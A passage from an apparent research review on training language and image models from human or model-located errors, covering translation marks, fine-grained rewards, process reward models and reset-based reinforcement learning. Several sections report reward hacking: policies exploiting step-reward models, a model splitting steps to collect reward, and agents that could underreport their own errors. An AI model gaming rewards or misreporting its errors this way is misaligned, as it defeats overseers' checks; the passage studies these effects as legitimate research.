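Marks matched corrections on TER and BLEU and differed significantly only on METEOR. For the same annotation effort, marks did better on TER and BLEU and tied on METEOR. This is good evidence that marking is an efficient use of a translator's time, at least once there is enough annotation. When different amounts of data were compared, marks became more efficient than corrections from about five and a half hours of total annotation.

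The evidence that the *location* of the errors mattered is much weaker. A single score per sentence, derived from the same marks, did almost as well as the marks themselves, although the paper's abstract states that marks allow "precise credit assignment". The score kept 1.0 of the 1.2 points gained on TER, 0.6 of the 0.7 on BLEU and 1.1 of the 1.5 on METEOR. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing how much of each sentence was wrong. Some of it didn't depend on that either, because random marks also improved on the baseline. Penalizing the marked words also added little, since ignoring them worked nearly as well.

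Error locations may still be useful. The experiment used single sentences, and in theory the advantage of a location over a verdict grows with the length of the output. The test may also have been too insensitive. Replacing the corrections with sentence-level scores didn't worsen results on any measure, even though corrections contain the right words. If the experiment couldn't detect the value of those words, it may also have missed the value of locations. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that comparison with references hides some differences. For instance, over-edited training data can lead a model away from the wording of the reference without making its translations worse.

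The sentence-level scores also came from people who had looked for individual errors. Their scores might have been less accurate if they had only rated each sentence.

Three bilingual raters compared 120 translations from the model trained on marks, and 120 from the model trained on corrections, with the baseline's translations. They rated 64% of the translations from the model trained on marks as at least as good as the baseline's, and 65.2% of those from the model trained on corrections. The model trained on corrections was more often better than the baseline (49.1% of cases, compared with 43.0%) and slightly less often worse (34.7%, compared with 36.4%). With so few translations, the six-point gap in how often the models beat the baseline could easily be due to chance. The raters did not judge the models trained on sentence-level scores or random marks, so the human evaluation can't show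 what the location of the marks contributed.

Agreement between participants was low for marks, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.201, compared with 0.542 for corrections. Individuals were also less consistent with marks when a sentence came up again, with an average alpha of 0.522, compared with 0.820 for corrections. The study leaves open how well participants agreed on where the errors were, because Kreutzer and colleagues put marks and corrections on the same scale by reducing each annotation to the share of words marked or changed in the sentence. Two people who each marked one word in a sentence would count as agreeing perfectly even if they marked different words.

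### Penalizing whole spans

The loss that Kreutzer and colleagues used rewards every unmarked word, including words written after an error. It also keeps lowering the probability of a marked word even after that word has become unlikely. *Learning from Others’ Mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) changed both features in its method, Training with Annotations (TWA).

Their training data consisted of existing machine translations in which professional translators had highlighted the errors and graded how serious each one was. Some of the training runs also used reference translations. Like the Heidelberg students, these translators could have done the translation themselves.

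For a marked span, TWA uses what is known as an unlikelihood loss. Leaving out the weight for severity, the loss is

−log(1 − P)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole span, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Training can reduce this loss by making any of the tokens less likely. It doesn't have to treat them all as equally wrong.

Applying the loss to the whole span matters because a wrong word often consists of several tokens, only one of which involves a real choice. Suppose a mistranslated name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.99 and 0.98. Once the model has written the first token, the other two follow almost automatically. If training applied the same kind of loss to each token separately, it would push down their logits in proportion to 0.60, 0.99 and 0.98, penalizing the two automatic tokens most. With the span loss, the proportions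 are about 0.56, 0.01 and 0.03, so nearly all of the penalty falls on the choice that led to the error.

Lowering log p directly, as Kreutzer and colleagues did, also concentrates the penalty on uncertain tokens, but that penalty does not fade as the tokens become less likely. The span loss scales the gradient by P/(1 − P), where P is the span's probability. This factor is 1.4 in the example and falls to 0.05 when P drops to 5%, so training barely changes a span's probability once the model has stopped producing it.

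TWA trains the model to make the tokens before the first error more probable. It ignores the unmarked tokens after that error because they continue a text that already contains a mistake. If a German translation contains the wrong noun, for example, a later pronoun may match that noun's gender and be right only because of the mistake. Researchers who label only the first error in a chain of reasoning have a similar worry about later steps.

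Zhang and colleagues compared TWA with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on only the better translations, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse output. They built the DPO pairs from the same annotated data. TWA outperformed these methods in both English–German and Chinese–English translation.

TWA's advantage over DPO suggests that a model can learn more from knowing where a translation fails than from knowing which translation is better, but the comparison isn't conclusive because the two methods also use different loss functions. TWA-seq, a version of TWA that works with whole translations instead of spans, is a closer comparison, and it also fell short of the full method. Unlike in the smaller study of TED talks, locating the errors seems to have helped more than scoring the whole translation. But the markers were professionals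 who also graded severity. An automatic annotator would be a poor replacement for them, since the one in the study reached an F1 score of only about 19 out of 100.

### Rewarding one sentence at a time

The reward models used to train chatbots usually give one score to a whole answer. They learn from people's choices between answers, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) splits the score into rewards for individual sentences and types of error. Its language models are small and old by current standards, but one of its experiments isolates the effect of locating errors unusually well.

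In that experiment, GPT-2 learned to continue web text without becoming toxic. The marker was Perspective, a program that scores how toxic a text is. In one version, the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. In the other, it received a reward after every sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence minus the toxicity after it. If the second sentence raised the toxicity from 0.1 to 0.6, the reward for that sentence was −0.5.

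The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant. Both versions therefore gave the model the same overall judgment, but only the sentence rewards showed where the toxicity came in. Wu and colleagues measured the toxicity of the worst of four continuations for each prompt. The average was 0.192 for the untrained model, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards. The continuations were at most 48 tokens long, so showing where the toxicity is can evidently help even with short texts.

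A difference in tuning may explain part of the gap in toxicity. Wu and colleagues tuned the two versions separately, and the version with sentence rewards ended up with a weaker penalty for departing from the original model. They also found that a stronger penalty leads to higher toxicity. However, the weaker penalty would not explain why the version with sentence rewards also produced more fluent text.

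In the main experiment, fifteen workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, chosen from about 70 who tried a qualification task, read answers that a model had written from supplied passages. They highlighted irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and, separately, false or unverifiable claims. To show that something was missing, they marked the sentence in the source passage that the answer should have used. Participants in the TED talk study had no way to mark omissions.

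Besides marking error spans, workers chose an error type for each span, saw a reference answer written by a person, and rewrote the faulty answer. Wu and colleagues trained two reward models on the marked spans to score relevance and factual accuracy. They trained a third, for completeness, on comparisons built with the help of the rewritten answers, so that reward depended on corrections.

Workers seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they often agreed when judging larger units of text. Two workers agreed on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent 83% of the time, on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time, and on whether an answer was complete 85% of the time. Unlike Krippendorff's alpha, these percentages do not correct for chance agreement. Wu and colleagues used them to decide how finely to divide the rewards, and chose sentences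 and parts of sentences instead of exact spans.

Fine-grained feedback had a modest overall advantage over preference feedback. Workers preferred the answers from fine-grained training in 30.5% of comparisons and those from preference training in 24.5%, and the other 45% were ties. The differences were clearer for specific kinds of error. Fine-grained training produced fewer factual errors, and its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. It barely reduced irrelevant or repetitive text compared with the starting model, whereas preference training increased it.

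The three rewards also competed with one another. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for relevance, answers became about three quarters longer because the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the reward for factual accuracy, the model tended to answer without using the passages, and it made up more facts. Without the reward for completeness, answers became shorter and left out relevant information. In general, a model can avoid having errors marked in its text by writing less, unless the markers can also point out what is missing.

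### Letting the model write the correction

The model can also correct the marked errors itself. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had the model repair what people disliked and then trained it on the results.

Four annotators, whose background the paper doesn't describe, read answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to demanding questions about a supplied document. They highlighted text they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, such as wordiness or a factual mistake, and could also write an explanation. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per answer. The highlights were roughly 80 words each, so they often covered something closer to a paragraph than a particular mistake.

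The same Llama model then rewrote the answer one disliked span at a time, from left to right. An answer with three disliked spans produced a chain of four versions, the original and one after each repair. CH-Wang and colleagues trained the model to prefer each version to the one before it. The 277 annotated answers gave 1,303 such pairs.

To compare training methods, the researchers had four people judge answers from different models side by side, then converted the judgments into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The table shows the ratings for models trained on different kinds of pairs.

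| Training data | Elo rating from people |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Choices between two answers | 1465 |
| Original and version with first disliked span rewritten | 1525 |
| Original and version with all disliked spans rewritten | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between stepwise rewriting and ordinary choices means that the stepwise model would win about 73% of comparisons. The evidence for this gap is thin, because it comes from only 263 human comparisons and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points. GPT-4 judged 2,898 comparisons and gave the stepwise model a clearer advantage of 253 points. Neither the human nor the GPT-4 judgments showed a significant difference between training on stepwise pairs and training on fully rewritten answers.

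These results support the combination of marks, reasons and rewriting, but they don't show how much locating the errors contributed. No model in the comparison learned from rewrites made without human feedback, so part of the improvement may come from letting the model revise its own work. CH-Wang and colleagues also didn't test highlights without reasons. They suggest this as future work and note that the model would then have to guess what was wrong. The reasons may well matter, because someone who highlights a whole paragraph could be objecting to its facts, its length or its tone.

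Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback*, tested leaving out parts of the feedback but always kept the corrections. Ten annotators from a vendor corrected models' explanations, chose the type of error, and described it, including the step where it occurred. On questions about sports, a Llama 2 model trained on all three kinds of feedback scored 75.5%. Leaving out the error type raised this to 76.5%, and leaving out the description, which contained the location, raised it to 79.5%. On a set of general questions, neither omission changed the score by more than half a point. Each test had only about 200 questions, so the four-point rise represents about eight answers. Adding the location of errors made no measurable difference when the model already had the corrections, though it might have helped a model without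 them.

### Marking regions of an image

People can often spot errors in images they couldn't produce themselves. Many people who can't draw a convincing hand will notice at once that a hand has six fingers. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had 27 trained annotators mark errors in 18,000 generated images. The task required careful looking but no artistic skill.

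Three annotators examined each image. They clicked on regions that looked distorted or implausible and on regions that didn't match the text prompt. They clicked instead of drawing boxes because it was much faster, and each click marked a disk with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. If an object was missing, annotators clicked on the word for it in the prompt, although Liang and colleagues found that absent objects remained ambiguous to label. Annotators also rated each image from 1 to 5 on four scales, including plausibility and overall quality.

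Annotators in the study by Liang and colleagues tended to mark faces and hands more than necessary. These parts do contain more faults in generated images, but people may also look at them more closely. A model trained on such marks could learn to predict faults wherever people look most. Liang and colleagues gave annotators frequent feedback to reduce this excess marking and considered the remaining effect minor.

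The researchers then trained a model to predict such annotations for new images. It located distortions better than mismatches with the prompt. Its maps of distorted regions had a correlation of 0.56 with the annotators' maps, compared with 0.21 for regions that didn't match the prompt. It found only 34% of the prompt words that annotators had marked as misrepresented or missing.

The main test of whether the feedback improved image generation used predicted scores, not the marked locations. For each of 12,564 prompts, Liang and colleagues generated eight images with Muse, Google's image model, and kept the one with the highest predicted plausibility score if the score passed a threshold. They then fine-tuned Muse on the selected images. Six people compared the original and fine-tuned models on 100 new prompts and judged the fine-tuned model more plausible in 52% of cases and less plausible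 in 17%. This result supports using predicted scores, a form of outcome feedback. The marks may have helped the predictor learn to score images, but the experiment didn't test that.

Liang and colleagues used the locations in a separate procedure called inpainting, in which a model regenerates one part of an image and leaves the rest unchanged. Their predictor identified the implausible region, Muse produced several replacements for it, and the predictor chose the one with the best score. This resembles a reset in a chain of reasoning. The examples look better than the originals, but the paper doesn't measure how often the procedure works.

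*Focus-N-Fix* (2025) later used error locations in training itself. Its method fine-tunes an image model to raise a reward score while changing the pixels outside the problem regions as little as possible. This is meant to avoid the drastic changes that training on a single score for the whole image often causes in parts that were fine. The regions come from a model trained on rich human feedback or from the attention maps of a classifier or reward model, and the system needs them only during training. The training signal is therefore a location plus a score, both produced automatically. Unlike in translation, the location limits where the model should make changes, while the reward already defines what counts as an improvement.

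### What marking costs

Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that marking errors needed "several orders of magnitude" less human effort than correcting them, but they measured a smaller saving. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, a useful saving but less than one order of magnitude. After allowing for differences between participants, talks and sentence lengths, correcting took 42 seconds longer per sentence. Correcting also took 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes, with 0.6 per character compared with 0.03 for marking.

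How much time marking errors saves depends on the task it replaces. The table lists the annotation times in the other studies. The time for images is about 3,000 hours of work divided by 54,000 annotations.

| Study | Task | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Mark errors in one answer and rewrite it | about 6 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues | Compare four answers in pairs | about 6 minutes |
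| Wu and colleagues | Write an answer | about 15 minutes |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Mark two answers, give reasons and choose the better one | 455 seconds |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Choose the better of two answers | 419 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Mark and score one image | about 200 seconds |

Marking errors is much less work than writing an answer or a correction, but it doesn't save time compared with choosing between answers. For long texts, much of the work in both tasks is reading carefully enough to form a judgment. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators who had chosen the better of two answers needed only 36 more seconds to highlight about ten spans in them and tick roughly 40 reasons. They had probably noticed most of the faults while choosing. The 36 seconds therefore applies to people who are comparing the answers anyway, and the study didn't time annotators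 who only marked.

The comparison by Wu and colleagues is equally hard to interpret in terms of price per answer, because a worker spent the same six minutes either marking errors in one answer in detail or comparing four answers less closely. The marks gave more information about each answer than the preference feedback did.

CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their method produces training pairs more than nine times as fast as ordinary choices, because every disliked span yields a pair. They caution against simply counting pairs, and one of their results supports this. Cutting the stepwise pairs from 1,303 to 277 lowered the model's rating only from 1634 to 1620.

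## Training reasoning models on the position of the first error

A program can often check the final answer to a math problem at almost no cost, so people's marks are worth collecting only if they add information that this check doesn't provide. Since 2022, researchers have studied what these marks add. In early work, people labeled the first wrong step in a model's solutions, and a second model learned from those labels to judge new solutions. In most later work, models rather than people find the errors.

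### Learning to judge steps from human labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and picked the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false or if a solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer, so even a true step could be marked.

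Uesato and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model. They treated every step before the marked one as correct, and the marked step and all later steps as incorrect, so 1,560 solutions yielded 9,856 step labels. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model, which also rated every step. In its training data, all steps of a solution had the same label, based only on whether the final answer was right.

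A language model with 70 billion parameters then wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and a reward model helped to choose one. The chosen answer was wrong for 14.1% of problems with the process reward model and 14.8% with the outcome reward model. Among chosen solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained a reasoning error with the process reward model and 4.4% with the outcome reward model, a difference smaller than the disagreement among raters. Reinforcement learning with the two reward models also gave nearly equal results. The process reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model and so had learned from both signals, which means the comparison didn't fully separate their effects.

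The outcome reward model judged steps well. Its ratings agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with labels based on the final answer, the kind it was trained on. The two kinds of label differ mainly on the correct early steps of failed solutions, which are labeled incorrect when only the final answer counts. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They caution that this may not hold in fields where bad steps often lead to good outcomes.

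Verdicts worked less well when the language model learned from them directly and had only a few written solutions to imitate. Of its solutions with the right answer, 12.4% contained a reasoning error, even after an outcome reward model had helped choose them. One solution to a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days stated that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and reached the right answer. Training the language model on the outcome reward model's ratings instead cut the error rate to 5.5%, without any human step labels.

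### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues attributed the near tie to the small amount of human data. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 harder problems and released them as the PRM800K dataset. Labelers rated each step positive, negative or neutral and, in nearly all the data, stopped at the first negative one. In an early phase that produced about 5% of the labels, they could also write their own step if every option was wrong.

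These labelers were not typical laypeople, because they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions to qualify, and the researchers later removed those whose labeling got worse. Labelers also saw the right final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings. They didn't see a reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one way of solving the problem.

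Lightman and colleagues mostly asked for labels on solutions that their current process reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer. The model must have missed at least one error in each solution, so the labels could teach it something new. In a simulation, a similar selection method made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

The trained reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Five steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.90, but if one drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18. A version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the highest-scoring solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems.

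On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model chose the correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. But the outcome reward model was trained on a different and much larger set of solutions, so we can't tell from this gap how much the step labels contributed.

For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues used the large process reward model as the marker for much smaller ones. They gave the same solutions three kinds of label:

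- **First-error labels** from the large reward model, which called a step wrong if it gave a negative label a probability above 20%.
- **Verdicts from the large reward model**, which passed a solution only if it found no wrong step.
- **Verdicts from a check of the final answer.**

Training on first-error labels gave the best reward models at every dataset size. The large reward model supplied both these labels and the verdicts they were compared with. The labels added only the error's location, so this is unusually direct evidence that the location helps. The verdicts also worked better than checks of the final answer, probably because those checks pass solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

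A model trained on human labels marked the solutions in this test. Lightman and colleagues also used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the study can't show how much a policy would learn from the same labels.

### Why training moved to final answers

In 2025, much of the work on reasoning turned to reinforcement learning with final-answer checks. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with rewards from fixed rules, solved 77.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek-V3, built from the same base with conventional training, solved 39.2%.

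The team had also tried process reward models early in the project and dropped them, for three reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labeling doesn't scale.
- A policy that learns from a model's step rewards will end up exploiting that model's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes extra resources.

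Guo and colleagues added that their failure doesn't prove that the approach can't work.

People marked 75,000 solutions for PRM800K, whereas Thinking Machines put the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 5.3 million attempts, about 70 times as many. People couldn't mark that many attempts during training, so a model has to do it. The objection about reward hacking applies mainly to methods that treat the model's scores as rewards to maximize, and less to methods that use the model only to find the first error.

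Final-answer rewards also have limits. In Guo and colleagues' early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, while models with 32 billion or more improved substantially. This is consistent with the theory that verdicts are enough only when a model's own attempts often reach good solutions. But a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialized in mathematics later reached 22.3% with the same kind of training, compared with 7.9% for its conventionally tuned version, so size was not decisive. For tasks such as writing, where no rule can reliably check the result, the team still relied on human-annotated data and ran reinforcement learning only briefly.

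### Rewarding the correct prefix

Liu and colleagues returned to process reward models, using them to locate errors. In their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), a program still checks every final answer, and a model finds the first error. The other training methods described below work the same way, with some variations. The results of all these methods are evidence about how much a learner gains from being told where an error is, but they can't show whether non-experts could locate it.

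VPPO trains a model as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at a question and numbers its steps.
2. A program checks each final answer.
3. In each failed attempt, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters scores the steps. The first step with a score below 0.8 counts as the first error.
4. Every token of a successful attempt gets a value of 1. In a failed attempt, tokens in the correct prefix get 0.5 and the rest get 0.
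5. The program averages the values within each attempt, takes the mean of these averages over the group, and subtracts it from every token's value. The result is the token's weight in training.

Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, and each of the other three has five equally long steps and goes wrong at step 3. The average value is 1 in the successful attempt and 0.2 in each failure, so the group mean is 0.4. VPPO gives tokens in the successful attempt a weight of +0.6, those in the correct prefixes +0.1, and those from the first error onwards −0.4. GRPO would give every token in the failed attempts about −0.58, which is −0.25 divided by the group's standard deviation. VPPO omits this division. If all four attempts fail at step 3, GRPO gives every token a weight of zero, but VPPO still gives +0.3 to the correct prefixes and −0.2 to the rest.

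When most attempts succeed, the group mean rises above 0.5 and the correct prefixes get negative weights again. Liu and colleagues therefore set these negative weights to zero for the most capable of their three models.

The table shows each model's average percentage accuracy on eight sets of mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem. "Whole-attempt score" is an earlier method that also locates the first error but gives the entire attempt one score based on its share of correct steps.

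| Model | Before training | GRPO | Whole-attempt score | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

Most of the improvement came from verdicts. GRPO raised the average by 6 to 20 points, and VPPO added another 1.4 to 1.9. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about two thirds of VPPO's added gain came from one competition, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%. The average gain on the other seven sets was half a point.

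The whole-attempt score did worse than GRPO on two models and barely better on the third. The location of the error seems to help only if training applies it to the right tokens. In the study of translated TED talks, by contrast, a single score per sentence kept most of the benefit of the marks. Solutions to mathematics problems are much longer than sentences, so one score for the whole text probably obscures more about where the error is.

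Rewarding correct prefixes may also preserve a wider range of approaches. With 128 attempts per question, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 59.9% of AIME questions after VPPO and 53.3% after GRPO. Qwen3-4B did not improve consistently, and with eight or sixteen attempts it did slightly worse after VPPO than after GRPO.

Liu and colleagues argue that failed attempts often contain progress worth keeping. On 8 of the 30 questions in AIME 2025, a model failed all 32 attempts but then solved the question by continuing from one of its own correct prefixes. They sampled 32 continuations from every prefix, which gave the model as many as 1,024 further tries per question. This weakens the evidence, because the model might also have solved some of these questions with that many fresh attempts.

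### Splitting work into more steps

VPPO also ran into reward hacking, even though it used the process reward model only to find errors. Its simplest form rewarded every token before the first error, and the number of steps in the model's solutions grew sharply during training. The model had learned to split up a large step that contained a mistake. If one long step contains three correct calculations and then a wrong one, the whole step counts as an error and gets no reward. If the model writes the same work as four short steps, the first three come before the error and are rewarded.

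The model could do this because a program found the boundaries between steps by looking for the words "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and the model could write those words anywhere. This gives some support to DeepSeek's objection that steps are hard to define.

Liu and colleagues countered the behavior by not rewarding the end of the correct prefix. The unrewarded span had as many tokens as the question, so it usually covered the small extra steps just before the error. Solutions then had far fewer steps, and accuracy improved. The span's length is a rule of thumb, and they don't expect it to be the best choice everywhere.

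The same problem could arise with human markers. If people mark the first wrong step and training rewards every step before it, a model can get more reward by adding correct but trivial steps, even if every mark is accurate.

### Going back to the error

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* describes Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), which restarts a failed attempt just before its first error. The model reads its own numbered thoughts and identifies the first wrong one. It then keeps everything before that thought and writes four new continuations. A program checks their final answers, and training compares the four with one another. Training updates the model only on the new text, because all four continuations share the same opening and their different results can't be due to it. The model also makes four ordinary attempts from the beginning.

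No outside marker locates the error, so the location adds no information the model couldn't produce itself. The location only determines where the model makes its attempts, and the verdicts on those attempts provide the feedback.

To test whether the choice of location mattered, the researchers built a version of SRPO that resets to a random thought and is otherwise the same. They trained two models, with 14 and 7 billion parameters, on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten sets of questions in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. SRPO scored highest of all the methods on seven of the ten sets with the larger model and on six with the smaller one. Random resets did about as well as GRPO, so SRPO's benefit seems to come from going back to the right place rather than from going back alone.

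Neither SRPO nor random resets improved the larger model's score on olympiad problems like those used in training, which was 26.0% before any training, 25.5% with SRPO and 25.7% with random resets. The model's biggest gains came on subjects outside the training data. On physics questions, it scored 45.5% with SRPO, 39.8% with random resets and 26.9% with GRPO. But the physics results varied widely among the three training runs, with a standard deviation of about 12 points for SRPO and 13 for random resets.

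The smaller model also trained on 383 programming problems, where the verdict on each program was the share of tests it passed. SRPO reached a given pass rate two to three times as fast as the other two methods and ended with a higher pass rate. The evaluation used the same problems with different tests, so it doesn't measure how well the skill transfers to new problems.

The researchers then checked the model's choice of reset point against the judgment of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In about half of the cases, the smaller model went back far enough to remove the mistake. At least one of the four continuations repaired the program in 28.7% of these cases, compared with 16.3% of the cases where the mistake remained.

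This difference is some evidence that more accurate locations would help, but the two groups may also contain different problems. A model might find its mistake more easily on a problem it is close to solving, and it would repair more of those programs anyway. The repair rate was nearly twice as high when the location was accurate, but even from a clean opening, all four continuations failed in 71.3% of cases.

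### Agents that diagnose their own errors

Error locations should be more useful for agents, because agents take long series of actions. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to do household tasks in a text-based game, shop online and search for answers to questions. After each attempt, the agent learns whether it succeeded and then lists its errors. Each entry gives the type of error, the step where it happened and an exact quotation from that step. A program discards entries whose quotation doesn't match the step.

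This feedback gives the type of each error as well as its location, and the type affects the size of the penalty. Zhu and colleagues calculate a weight for each type from outcomes. If attempts with many repeated searches fail more often than other attempts at the same task, repeated searching gets a higher weight. Training divides a penalty among the faulty steps according to these weights. The total penalty is always smaller than the difference in reward between success and failure, so a success with faulty steps still earns more than a failure.

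An agent that writes its own error reports could try to avoid penalties by reporting fewer errors. To remove the direct incentive to do this, the method never applies these penalties to the text of the reports during training. The method also initially needs a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write diagnoses for the agent to imitate.

In the household game, the agents made a group of eight attempts at each task. GRPO learns nothing when all eight attempts have the same outcome, so it had a usable signal in 41% of groups. FAULT can still compare the errors within those attempts, and it had a usable signal in 95% of groups.

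The table shows results for an agent with 4 billion parameters. All three methods started from the model that had already learned to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol's diagnoses. GiGPO compares attempts whenever they pass through the same situation, without diagnosing errors.

| Task | Most steps allowed | GRPO | GiGPO | FAULT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household game, success rate | 30 | 71.6 | 80.6 | 91.0 |
| Online shopping, average score | 15 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 88.5 |
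| Search, accuracy | 4 | 45.7 | 46.5 | 43.8 |

Diagnosis helped most on the longest tasks and hurt performance on the shortest. This fits the theory that knowing an error's location helps more as outputs get longer, but three tasks that differ in many other ways can't establish the pattern. On the shopping task, FAULT also trained on a score that gave credit for partly right purchases, while the other methods did not.

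Starting from the imitated diagnoses raised GRPO's success rate in the household game from 49.3% to 71.6%. More than half of the 42-point gap between FAULT and ordinary GRPO therefore came from this starting point, before any error affected a reward.

Zhu and colleagues asked another model to identify the decisive error in each of 300 failed attempts, meaning the earliest step whose correction would most likely have led to success. FAULT had put its largest penalty on that step in 82 attempts, and GiGPO had done so in 21. An agent can apparently benefit from locations that are often wrong, at least when final outcomes limit the harm from the wrong ones.

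Zhu and colleagues also ran a version that spread the penalty over every step, and it succeeded on 77.6% of household tasks. The drop from 91.0% is weak evidence for the value of locating errors, because that version was also an earlier design with a different penalty size, and its calculation of how much to penalize each error failed during training.

*Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trained models that answer questions about medical images. When the final answer is wrong, the method penalizes faulty reasoning steps. The penalty is about 2.7 times as large for a fault in the first step as for one in the last, on the premise that early mistakes cause later ones. The method beat GRPO on average for all four models tested, and the share of failures that began early fell from 58.6% to 13.4%.

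GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning in that study, with access to the right answer and a reference explanation. It also rewarded sound steps, using the same criteria that the study had first used to measure errors. Early failures may therefore have fallen partly because the trained model reasoned better and partly because it had learned to produce steps that GPT-5-mini would accept.

### Finding errors without step labels

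Developers may not need to collect error locations if a model can learn to find errors from final-answer checks alone. The outcome reward model in Uesato and colleagues' study was an early sign that this kind of learning is possible. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LCA, a training method designed for it.

They start from the assumption that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong. Their model reads a solution and estimates, after each step t, the probability pₜ that an error has occurred so far. Training combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution:

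p̂ = Σₜ wₜpₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

It then compares p̂ with the verdict on the final answer. The weights wₜ add up to 1 and are larger where the model's estimated probability of an error is higher. The setting α controls how much larger. As α increases from near zero, p̂ moves from the highest estimate toward the average of all of them.

Suppose the estimates for a five-step solution are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, indicating a likely error at step 3. With α = 1, the combined prediction is 0.72. If the final answer is wrong, training raises the estimates, most strongly from step 3 onwards. The estimates for the two correct opening steps also rise a little, but similar steps occur in successful solutions, where training lowers their estimates. Over many solutions, only the steps associated with failure should keep high estimates.

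Using only the highest estimate failed in practice, though it seems the more natural choice. The last estimate covers the whole solution, so the model could predict the verdict from it alone and give meaningless estimates everywhere else. The softer weights prevent this by making every step contribute to the prediction.

On ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find the first error in a solution, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with LCA scored 40.2 out of 100, compared with 38.1 for the best competing method that learned only from verdicts. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct solutions and on faulty ones. The LCA model scored 65.7 on grade-school questions and 19.9 on the hardest set. Jia, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that LCA still trails models trained on human step labels.

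In a separate experiment with PRM800K, LCA was trained only on whether each solution contained an error, yet it performed almost as well as a model trained on every human step label. Ordinary use would be less favorable, because the verdicts in this experiment came from the human step labels rather than from a check of the final answer, which can accept solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The close match also depended on a well-chosen value of α.

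These results weaken the case for collecting locations in mathematics, where programs can produce millions of verdicts. They are less relevant to work with no answer to check, where a person who gives a careful verdict has usually found the first mistake as well. In that case, LCA would save the marker very little effort, and discarding the location would waste information the marker already had.

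## What a correction adds once the error has been found

Two experiments tested whether language models can find the right step themselves once their first mistake has been located, and they reached opposite results. On simple puzzles, a model that resumed from its first mistake corrected many of its wrong answers. On mathematics problems that a model had failed 128 times, resuming from the mistake didn't help at all, but supplying a single corrected step raised the success rate about twentyfold.

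### Repairing mistakes in simple puzzles

Tyen and colleagues ran the puzzle experiment on BIG-Bench Mistake, their dataset of 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 model with labels for the first logical error. The solutions cover five tasks: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order. For the first four tasks, at least three annotators without domain expertise checked each solution, and the majority's answer became the label. The annotators agreed almost perfectly and supplied 1,200 of the labels. A program produced most of the labels for the bracket task.

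The repair procedure, which Tyen and colleagues call backtracking, has four steps:

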